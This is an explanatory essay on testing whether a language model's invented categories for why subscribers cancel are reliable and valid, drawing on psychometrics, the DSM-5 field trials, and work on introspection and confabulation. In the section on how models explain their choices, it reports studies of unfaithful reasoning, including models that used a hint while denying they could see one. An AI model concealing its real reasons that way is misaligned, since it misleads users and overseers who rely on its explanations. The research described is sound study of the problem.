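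The company can plant known groups in the same way. Employees agree on five reasons for leaving and write messages for each, with only a handful for one of them. The model gets the messages in random order and proposes five categories. The adjusted Rand index then measures how closely its groups match the employees'. As with agreement scores, the tester should check the rare reason separately.

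## Testing whether consistent categories measure something real

A framework can do well on all the tests so far and still be wrong about why customers leave. Suppose many customers blame the price because it is a polite excuse. The model would label their messages "price" in every run, other models and the employees would agree, and a newly invented framework would probably have a price category too. The company would then send discounts to people who had left for other reasons.

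Nobody can directly observe why a customer left, so the company has no correct answers to check the labels against. Psychologists face the same problem with attributes such as anxiety. They call such an attribute a construct, and they call the degree to which a test measures it the test's construct validity.

### Predictions that give a category its meaning

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to check a measure when no perfect standard exists. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws or rough regularities that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers use the network to predict how test scores should relate to other facts, then test those predictions.

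Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, and other evidence can help distinguish between them. High scorers also seem tense to the other members of their fraternity (0.45) and score high on an established anxiety scale (0.68). Their scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

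Categories can also match outside facts too closely. Churchgoers and other people should score differently on a test of attitudes to the church, but if the test separated them perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance. Similarly, a category for customers who left over price should not perfectly predict who accepts a discount, because some of those customers will refuse it after already paying for a competitor's app.

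For the company's five categories, a first network might look like this:

| Category | What the company's records should show |
|---|---|
| Price | Steady use until the end, and more cancellations just after a price rise |
| Declining value | Use that fell over the months before the customer left |
| Friction | More error reports and requests for help |
| Life change | A sudden stop, with no earlier complaint |
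| Loss of trust | A disputed charge or a formal complaint |

The company should write down these predictions before looking at the records, because it could explain almost any result afterwards. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "Rationalization is not construct validation." Schimmack (2021) complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against such a network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

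When a prediction fails, the labels, the records or the theory may be wrong. If customers labelled "declining value" were using the app as much as before, the model may have mislabelled them, or the app may have counted automatic log-ins. People may also tire of a service without using it less.

A loose network has the opposite weakness, since too many categories can satisfy it. After a price rise, some people might cancel because they can't afford the new fee, and others because they realize they never open the app. The prediction about steady use helps distinguish these groups because it fits only the first.

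Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. People accepted thermometers partly because the readings matched what felt hot or cold, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. The employees' labels are likewise a sensible first standard for judging the model's labels, but if the company's records repeatedly fit the model's labels better, the employees may be the ones misreading the messages.

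### Agreement between unlike methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity at two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. Agreement between two runs of one model is therefore mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement with a second model is slightly better evidence of validity, and agreement with log-in records is much better evidence because the records don't depend on anybody's reading of the message.

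Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different things should agree less than measures of the same thing. They propose measuring several attributes by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

In one of their cases, a study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.74. The children also took a word-association test of the same traits, but the courtesy ratings and the courtesy test scores had a correlation of only 0.13. Most of what the ratings had in common came from the rating method, perhaps because children who liked a classmate rated everything about that classmate highly.

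They also discuss a test of "social intelligence" with parts on remembering faces, judging jokes and recognising states of mind. In their table, these parts correlate with one another at 0.28 on average, and with unlike parts of an ordinary intelligence test, such as memory for faces with vocabulary, at 0.33. The test had a plausible name and sensible parts, but the results gave no sign that it measured a separate ability.

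The company can run a small version of this comparison by phoning some former customers. An interviewer who hasn't seen the labels asks separate yes-or-no questions about price, declining value and friction. The model answers the same three questions about each customer's message. Its answers about price should match the interview answers about price better than they match the answers about friction. If the model answers "yes" to everything when a message is angry, its three answers will correlate with each other, but they won't show this pattern of matches with the interviews.

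The separate questions matter because, if each message can have only one label, a message labelled "price" can't also be labelled "friction", so the two categories will look distinct whether or not they are.

### Uses and causes

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a judgement about what people conclude from a score and what they do with it, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not another. Messick uses "score" for any way of coding regularities in behaviour, which would include the company's labels. Evidence for the labels' validity should cover both what they mean and the consequences of using them.

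He names two main threats. A measure can be too narrow, as the five categories would be if none covered customers who left for a competitor. It can also be affected by something irrelevant, such as a customer's politeness or command of English. Both problems can occur at once, and neither necessarily lowers agreement between runs.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity much more simply in *The Concept of Validity*. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They think researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores, and they object to defining validity by how the attribute relates to other attributes.

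For the company, that process has two steps. The customer's reason has to affect what she writes, and her message has to affect the label. The company can test the second step by editing messages. Replacing a complaint about the fee with one about crashes should change the label from "price" to "friction", but making the message longer or angrier shouldn't. Editing can't test the first step, because a customer who blames the fee just to be polite will get the "price" label however accurately the model classifies messages.

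The stricter definition suits a chart headed "Why customers leave", which makes a claim about causes. Messick's approach suits deciding who should get a discount, where the labels could be useful even if "price" covers several motives. It is also easier to apply, because we may be unable to show that something like "declining value" exists as a separate cause; for example, a customer may never have distinguished her boredom with the app from her irritation at the fee.

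### How unreliable labels hide a real link

Random error weakens the link between a measure and anything it ought to predict. Psychologists usually treat a score as a true value plus error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. If the errors in two measures are independent, they make each set of scores more spread out without making the two sets vary together. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

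$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the two reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81. The square root of their product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Since a true correlation can't be more than 1, the observed one should not exceed 0.72, apart from chance variation in the sample. If the true correlation is 0.50, the observed one should be about 0.36.

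This attenuation formula is for numerical scores. It applies to the whole framework only by analogy, because five unordered categories have no single correlation with another variable. The effect is easiest to see with one yes-or-no label.

Suppose that half of the customers really left over price, and that a discount brings back 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. The model labels 20% of each group wrongly. Of the customers it labels "price", 80% really left over price, so 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% return. Of the remaining customers, 14% return. The measured gap is therefore 12 percentage points, although the real gap is 20.

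If the model makes these mistakes at random, two runs will agree on 68% of the messages, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, which is also 12 points divided by 20. If the model instead mislabels the same 20% of customers every time, kappa will be 1, but the gap will still be only 12 points. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a strong link with anything outside the labels.

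### What happened in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have spent decades trying to make a set of invented categories reliable. In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of the main American list of diagnoses, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). It gave explicit criteria for each diagnosis, largely so that different clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis.

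Before the fifth edition, researchers tested draft diagnoses at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, as *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. These were some of the results for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
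| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder (one centre) | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 |

The researchers called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", although most of that range is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. They had some reason to be lenient, because these trials included ordinary patients, many with several conditions, while earlier trials had often used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians.

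The low figure for depression is striking because its criteria hadn't changed from the previous edition. The researchers suggest this could have happened if one clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, while another attributed all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. They would agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three. The company would get the same result if one coder listed every reason in a message and another listed only the main one.

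Agreement also varied by centre. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at one centre and 0.27 at another. Agreement therefore depends on the particular raters and patients as well as the written definition, so the company's own figure may not hold for next year's messages.

The field trials report acknowledges that diagnoses can be reliable without being valid. Clinicians could agree perfectly about who has a fever, but patients with fevers don't all have the same disease. For evidence that a diagnosis is valid, psychiatrists check whether the disorder has clear boundaries with other disorders and tends to run in families. They also check whether patients with the diagnosis respond to the same treatments, have a similar course of illness and share laboratory findings.

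Many diagnoses do poorly by these standards. For example, the same antidepressants often help people with depression, generalised anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. This is a reason to doubt the boundaries between the three, but it doesn't prove that they are one condition, because a single drug can help with different problems, as aspirin does with headaches and sprains.

Low reliability can also come from a poor definition of a real difference. According to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, antidepressants work much less well for depressed patients who are also anxious, so the combination matters for treatment. Yet clinicians agreed on the proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression no more often than chance would predict.

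*What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, in Psychiatric News, reported that the manual's editors had heavily revised or stopped proposing the three diagnoses with "unacceptable" reliability. But they kept major depressive disorder despite its kappa of 0.28, so kappa was not their only test. Keeping it is defensible if other evidence supports the diagnosis, and decades of research on depression may provide that evidence. An invented framework has no such history, so the company has less reason to keep a category that its coders can't apply consistently.

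### Consistent answers that are wrong

Models can also be consistently wrong, as Mancoridis and Hitzig's work on the "consistency dilemma" suggested. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often this happens on finance questions with known answers, mostly from professional exams. Despite the title, the models answered questions rather than grading answers.

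GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question in its original form and in up to ten kinds of altered versions, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a different order of options. Each kind had three variants. The researchers scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high. The figures below cover both models:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
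| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as highly consistent ones, so inconsistency was a useful warning sign. But nearly 90% of all answers were highly consistent, and these included 60% of the mistakes. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. For more than three-quarters of the consistent mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so asking again wouldn't have helped.

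Using both models would also have missed many of these errors. Both were consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent.

The exact percentages won't carry over to cancellation messages, but Zhang and colleagues' practical advice still applies. They recommend checking a small sample with known answers before trusting consistency in a new field. The company should therefore have employees read some of the messages that every run labelled the same way, as well as the ones on which the runs disagreed. If about 6% of the consistent labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about six mistakes, enough to show whether they follow a pattern.

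### Checking a label against the original text

Invented categories have no answer key, and people's labels can be careless or biased. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, proposes a test that needs no human labels. It is based on the idea that a good label should contain enough information to help recreate the text.

The test works like this:

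1. A model labels a passage, for example as having negative sentiment.
2. The model writes many new passages with that label, following a short description of the original's subject, length and style.
3. A program scores how similar each new passage is to the original in meaning, then takes the average.
4. The program repeats the comparison many times with one of the model's own passages in place of the original. This shows what scores to expect when the label is right.
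5. If the original scores lower than 95% of these comparisons, the label fails.

Two further checks guard against circular results. When the model labels its own new passages, it should nearly always assign the label it wrote them for. Passages written for different labels should also differ from one another.

Hansen tried this on five passages, including a Reddit comment and part of a bank's annual report. When the choices were positive, neutral and negative sentiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels all passed. On a five-point scale, the label "mostly negative" failed for both passages that received it. When the model labelled passages written to be "mostly negative", it returned that label only 5% to 7% of the time.

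The test also rejected the model's incorrect label saying that the bank's report discussed investments. But it rejected a clearly correct label too, which said that a passage from an earnings call discussed technology.

The check that different labels produce different passages looks too weak. It compares the similarity between two sets of passages with the similarity between new sets written in the same way, so even two nearly identical labels should usually pass. Hansen's figures suggest that this weakness matters. The model labelled the earnings call positive, and the real passage scored 0.626, above the similarity of 0.609 needed to pass as positive. Passages the model had written to be neutral also averaged 0.626, so a typical neutral passage would have passed as positive. A stricter version would require passages written for the other labels to fall below the threshold.

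In a larger trial, Hansen used sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. Where the people had all agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed the test and 92% matched the human labels. Where people had often disagreed, 68% passed and 65% matched. Hansen argues that in some of the mismatches the model detected economic meaning that people had missed, and a few of the printed examples are persuasive. But Hansen accepts that the test can't show whether the model or the people were right.

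The test can completely miss an error if the model misunderstands a label in the same way when it reads and when it writes, because the two mistakes cancel out. Hansen considers this unlikely for sentiment, where the words have settled meanings. It is a bigger risk for an invented category such as "declining value". The test usefully adds to having the model write and judge examples, because it also compares those examples with a real message, but it can't show whether the customer meant what she wrote.

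### Do the categories predict anything?

The company can find out what its former customers do next, which is evidence that most of these studies lacked. If the "price" label means what the codebook says, a discount should bring back a larger share of the customers with that label than of the others.

Simply sending everyone a discount would be a poor test. Customers labelled "price" might return more often anyway, since by definition they still want the service. The company should instead label the messages first, then choose at random who gets a plain invitation to return, a half-price offer or personal help with using the app. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

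| Label | Plain invitation | Half-price offer | Personal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 6% | 24% | 7% |
| Declining value | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Friction | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Life change | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Loss of trust | 3% | 4% | 4% |

The half-price offer raises the return rate by 18 percentage points for customers labelled "price" and by 4 for those labelled "declining value". With 100 customers in each cell of the table, the margin of error on the first figure is about 10 points. The difference between the two figures is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The experiment would need 1,500 customers, while 200 messages were enough to measure agreement.

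A good result would show that the "price" label picks out people who respond to a lower price. It would be weaker evidence that they left because of price, since someone might cancel because the app crashes but put up with the crashes at half the price.

### Do they add anything to simpler facts?

The company already knows what each customer paid, how long she subscribed and how often she used the app. It could also search the messages for words such as "expensive". If these facts predict who returns as well as the five categories do, the framework isn't worth the effort of applying it.

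To find out, the company predicts returns from the records alone, then from the records plus the labels, and compares the two predictions on customers whose data it didn't use to build either one. A common measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen customer who returned above one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the records alone score 0.70, the records plus a word search score 0.74, and the records plus the model's labels score 0.75, then reading the messages helps, but the model's definitions add very little beyond a search for a few words.

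Labels can be valid without adding information to existing data. If the model applies "declining value" to exactly the customers whose use had fallen, that is good convergent evidence that the label is valid, but the company could have used the log-in records instead. The control framework built from random groups is also a useful comparison, because its labels should predict returns less well than the real framework's labels.

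*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a taxonomy of language models' weaknesses. A program grouped test questions mainly by which of 18 models got them wrong, and a model named the groups. Saban then repeatedly rebuilt the taxonomy without one of the models and tried to predict which groups the missing model would often fail in. Assuming that it would fail where most others did gave an AUC of 0.74, while copying the results of the most similar model gave 0.88.

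Testing on a model that wasn't used to build the taxonomy was a sound choice, and the result suggests that the groups capture weaknesses that similar models share. But both methods used the same groups, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.88 shows the value of choosing a similar model, not of the taxonomy.

Another of Saban's comparisons tests the taxonomy more directly, by using a small number of questions to rank a new model's weaknesses. With 50 questions spread over the taxonomy's groups, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.64 when the questions were spread over the original benchmarks and 0.34 when they were chosen at random. With 100 questions, the taxonomy's lead disappeared (0.74 against 0.76 for the benchmarks).

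Even the early lead is hard to interpret, because the task was to rank weaknesses in the taxonomy's own groups, which gave an advantage to questions chosen to cover those groups. The company's test avoids this problem because whether a customer comes back doesn't depend on how anyone defined the categories.

### Do they differ from one another?

In the table of offers, the price group responds to the discount and the friction group to personal help. This is good evidence that the two categories measure different things, because a general willingness to return would have raised both groups' response rates to both offers.

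The offers had little effect on either the declining value group or the life change group, and the small gaps between the two are well within the margin of error. The company could merge these groups when deciding whom to send these offers, without any loss that the experiment could detect.

That wouldn't show that the categories are identical. A customer who left when she had a baby may come back on her own two years later, while one who got bored may not. The company could check this later, as long as it keeps the original labels. It might also find that a message about new features wins back the bored customers.

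If the two groups still behave alike in a much larger sample, regardless of what the company offers or how long it waits, the distinction may describe how people write about leaving more than why they leave. The company could keep using both labels to sort messages, but it would have little basis for reporting them as separate causes of cancellation.

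## Does failure show that the framework was confabulated?

Suppose the company's framework does badly. Two runs of the model agree on barely half the messages, and the employees do little better. It is tempting to conclude that the model never analysed the old messages and simply made its categories up. The argument runs like this:

1. Somebody who finds real distinctions in a set of messages can draw them again.
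2. The model can't draw its distinctions again.
3. So the model never found any, and its framework is a confabulation.

The opening premise is a rule of thumb about people, and it has exceptions even among them. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse and still write notes that don't help a colleague notice it. The session that labels the new messages is in the colleague's position. It never saw the old messages, so anything the first session noticed but left out of the codebook is lost. Using the same model for both sessions doesn't seem to help, as the audit by Tamme and colleagues suggested.

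Failing the test also doesn't establish that the model is unable to apply the framework consistently, which the argument requires. A model that labels inconsistently with one prompt may do better with a reminder or an example.

Even if the model really can't apply its categories consistently, it may still have based them on the material. An analyst can study material closely and still produce categories that nobody can apply consistently. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials couldn't agree on which patients had mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, but the psychiatrists who proposed the diagnosis had presumably seen patients who were both anxious and depressed.

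Confabulated frameworks probably fail consistency tests more often than sound ones, so a failure is some evidence of confabulation. The strength of this evidence depends on how confabulation works and how often sound frameworks also fail.

### How people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

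Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation look for a plausible cause of their choice rather than observing the actual one. The knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table.

Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, supports this explanation. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each one affected the ratings. The women then reported how much they thought each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

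| Rating | Correlation between the women's reports and the real effects | Correlation between the women's reports and the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were mostly wrong about three of the four ratings, and the outsiders were wrong in the same way. Agreement therefore doesn't rule out confabulation. Several models that agree on why customers cancel could likewise be repeating common beliefs about customers.

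Accuracy doesn't rule out confabulation either. The women were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The company can test its framework in a similar way. In each of several fresh sessions, it asks the model for five reasons why people cancel a subscription app, without showing it any messages. The model then labels the held-out messages with each of these new frameworks and with the original. If all the frameworks group the messages in nearly the same way, the original is no evidence that the model learned anything from the old batch.

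The psychological evidence is well known but disputed. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only part of the cause, so some people may have been right that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that the stocking study doesn't show people to be wrong about the process. That distinction won't help the company much, because it wants to know what caused the model to produce these five categories.

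### How models explain theirs

An explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this difference as especially important for language models because their persuasive explanations can hide mistakes.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that adding text that suggested a particular answer shifted models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion (recounted in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Later researchers found that models trained to reason at length sometimes used a hint while denying that they could see one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning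 a hint. That is fair, since every explanation leaves something out, but it is a weaker defense of a model that denies the hint is there.

Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case in which Claude gave a sensible but wrong explanation of how it had done a sum. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate (about 92) with a separate calculation of the last digit (5) to get 95. When researchers asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools (add the ones, carry, then add the tens), which works but wasn't the one it had used.

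A model can also follow a rule consistently while describing it badly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden, randomly chosen preferences about five features of a product, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The model saw only which product each character chose. In separate sessions, the researchers asked it how much weight each character gave each feature.

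Partway through training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions barely matched its own choices (0.25). With three times as much training, the correlation rose to 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for descriptions, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Smaller models with the same training learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

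At the earlier stage, anyone predicting the model's choices from its descriptions would have done badly and might have concluded that it had no stable preferences. The company could make the same mistake, because its model may have grouped the old messages by a real difference and then written definitions that miss it.

Asking the model whether it derived the categories from the messages is unlikely to settle the question. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight fairly small models as they worked, then asked them whether anything had changed. None could tell real alterations from sham ones better than chance. Yet a simple program that read the internal activity of two of the models detected the alterations 75% of the time in one and 96% in the other, so the information was available inside those models.

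Training can improve such reports. One model trained to report this kind of alteration classified all 200 test trials correctly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain their behaviour could keep track of later changes in it. But neither result concerns where a framework came from, and an ordinary chatbot may have had no training in reporting that.

### Answers that change in meaning

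Another approach ignores the model's explanations and measures how much its answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation as a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed. In their example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right target (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D).

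To detect this, they ask a question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, a simple version of semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0. If seven name one drug target and three name a different one, the score is 0.61, and an even split scores 0.69. A higher score suggests that the model is guessing.

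Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time. A version that measured variation in exact wording did so 69% of the time. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

The method suits factual questions because contradictory answers can't all be right. With frameworks, though, one session might sort customers by why they left and another by what would bring them back, and both could be sound. This variation would show that the customers can be divided in several ways, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model was guessing.

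Frameworks are also harder to compare by meaning. To apply their method to short biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had to split them into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. A framework is harder to split because its categories depend on each other. For example, widening the definition of "price" takes messages away from "declining value".

Semantic entropy transfers better to individual labels. With a frozen codebook, the question "Which category does this message belong to?" has a short list of possible answers, and the company can calculate the entropy of the labels from ten runs. But a high score may only mean that the message is a borderline case. In a similar example from Farquhar and colleagues' results, a model said in some answers that a television service launched in 1998, and in others that it launched on 1 October 1998. Their program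 treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

A low score can also mislead, because the method isn't designed to catch mistakes that a model learned in training and repeats every time. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the related point that an explanation can be confident and have low entropy but still be invalid.

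Researchers disagree on whether confabulations should be inconsistent. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes them as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers, much as Farquhar and colleagues do. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word in almost the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal also worked on Farquhar's paper on semantic entropy. They ask a model reworded versions of a question it got wrong. If it answers any version correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion", and if it is confidently wrong every time, they call it a confabulation.

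By this definition, 36% of two small models' wrong answers were confabulations and 62% were semantic illusions. When some prompts invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty about most of those questions at least once. Many of the persistent errors therefore came from questions that the models would have declined to answer if given the option.

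Neither definition quite covers the company's problem, which is where the categories came from, however steadily the model applies them.

### Other reasons for a failure

A sound distinction can fail in use because its definition is poorly worded. When Beesetty gave a model judge the instructions that human readers had used, most of the judge's disagreement with those readers disappeared. The company can test for this by comparing sorting by example with sorting by definition. It asks the session that invented the framework to assign the old messages to its categories, then shows fresh sessions ten messages from each group, labeled with a code instead of the category's name. Those sessions sort the remaining old messages by resemblance, while others sort them using the definitions. If the sessions using examples return many more messages to their original groups, the messages in each group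 have something in common that the definitions miss.

Other distinctions are sound but have blurred edges. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man has to lose to be bald, but many men clearly are or aren't. The line between losing interest in an app and resenting its fee can be similarly unclear. People's standards also shift as they see more cases, as practitioners found when grading a model's answers, but that doesn't mean they had no standards to begin with.

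If the labels are unstable because the categories have vague boundaries, people should also disagree about most of the messages whose labels change. Suppose that 60 of the company's 200 messages change labels between runs. If the employees disagree about 50 of those 60 but agree on nearly all the others, the framework probably works for clear cases but has many borderline ones. If they disagree just as often about the other 140, the categories have no clear cases, and borderline messages can't explain the failure.

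The model may also have an ability it doesn't use. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In one test, each story involved a person who lacked important information, such as a shopper who couldn't see that an item was defective. The models had to identify what the person knew, predict what the person would do, and judge the person's behaviour.

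Llama 3.1 (8B) correctly identified what people knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model presumably kept predicting that people would act on information they didn't have.

A reminder of the person's mental state raised the score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Adding brief training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Together they closed much of the gap, and most of the improvement came from the reminder alone.

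The result is encouraging, but 63.2% is not far above guessing. Saxena and colleagues also warn that recovery doesn't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand, because the help may have supplied some of it. The improvements were also uneven. Showing Llama a related question with its answer raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. In a harder test, where people's mental states changed over time, the best of three models, all small by current standards, got only 42.2% right even with a table of those states.

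The company can try a reminder of its own by having the model answer the questions the definitions depend on, such as whether the customer still wants the service, before it chooses a label. If the labels become much more consistent, the model was able to apply the rules but wasn't doing so reliably. The company should try the same reminder with a control framework built from random groups, because reminders might make the model more consistent with meaningless categories too.

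### Ability behind a failure

Gaps like these fit Queloz and Beckmann's view that a model's answers come from many mechanisms of uneven quality. They call language models "polyphonic" for this reason, and compare each one to a jury with no foreman whose members change every day. Each panel reads the notes earlier panels left and adds its own, and at the end the jury has to give a single verdict. On this view, a wrong answer doesn't prove that none of the model's mechanisms captured the framework.

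A sound mechanism can still fail to produce a good answer. It may stay inactive, or the model may apply it to a garbled version of the problem. Less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have to answer before it has done enough work.

One of their examples is a small model that learned to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Some of its routes implied impossible streets, and the researchers who trained it concluded that it was very far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity. The mistakes came from the mechanism that tracked the taxi's position, which became unreliable on unusually long trips and detours. In another case, a model failed at balancing brackets because its poor mechanisms outweighed its good ones. Strengthening the good ones raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly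 100%.

Queloz and Beckmann use this account to answer the charge of "Potemkin understanding". They argue that GPT-4o had some understanding of the rhyme scheme even when it broke it, because it could still explain the scheme and spot the mistake. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the mechanism for writing the rhyme was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden.

This is a good objection to the premise that anyone who finds a distinction can draw it again. In people, explaining a distinction, using it and spotting mistakes with it usually go together. If separate mechanisms support these abilities in a model, failing at one is weaker evidence about the others than it would be in a person.

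The objection has limits. Anyone can defend a bad framework by supposing that the model has a hidden ability, and the company can't look inside a commercial model to check. Most of the evidence also comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if a sound mechanism controls its answer. By that standard, a model that mislabels the message about the unused app doesn't understand that case, whatever abilities it has elsewhere. Such errors would also make the company's chart wrong, whether or not the model has a hidden ability.

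Their account is also a reason to be careful when a model succeeds. Another small model reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative, but it relied partly on actors' names that happened to be associated with good or bad reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the model's answer.

### What a failure does to the odds

The weight of a failure depends on how often confabulated and sound frameworks each fail. Suppose the company starts out thinking that its framework is equally likely to be confabulated or sound. Suppose also that 60% of confabulated frameworks fail the test and 20% of sound ones do. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works for 100 frameworks of each kind:

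| | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 confabulated frameworks | 60 | 40 |
| 100 sound frameworks | 20 | 80 |
| Share that are confabulated | 60/80 = 75% | 40/120 = 33% |

A failure raises the probability of confabulation from 50% to 75%, and a pass lowers it to 33%. But if half of sound frameworks fail, perhaps because first drafts tend to have vague definitions, a failure raises the probability only to 55% (60/110). The company would then still know that the labels were unreliable, but it would have learned almost nothing about where its framework came from.

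The same calculation works for any starting point with odds, which are the probability that the framework is confabulated divided by the probability that it is sound:

$$\text{odds after a failure} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{confabulated})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound})}$$

The fraction is 3 with the original figures and 1.2 if half of sound frameworks fail. The conclusion also depends heavily on how likely confabulation seemed before the test. With a fraction of 3, a company that initially put the probability at 20% would raise it to 43%, and one that started at 80% would raise it to 92%.

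One vague definition can cause the framework to fail both in repeated runs and when employees use it, so the second failure adds less evidence of confabulation than the first. Multiplying even odds by 3 for each failure would give 9 to 1, or 90%, which is too high. The company would learn more by improving the definitions and testing again on new messages.

In this example, a framework that passes still has a one-in-three chance of being confabulated, because made-up categories can be easy to apply, whether they are stock categories or come from random groups. If confabulated frameworks passed as often as sound ones, the test result would not change the odds.

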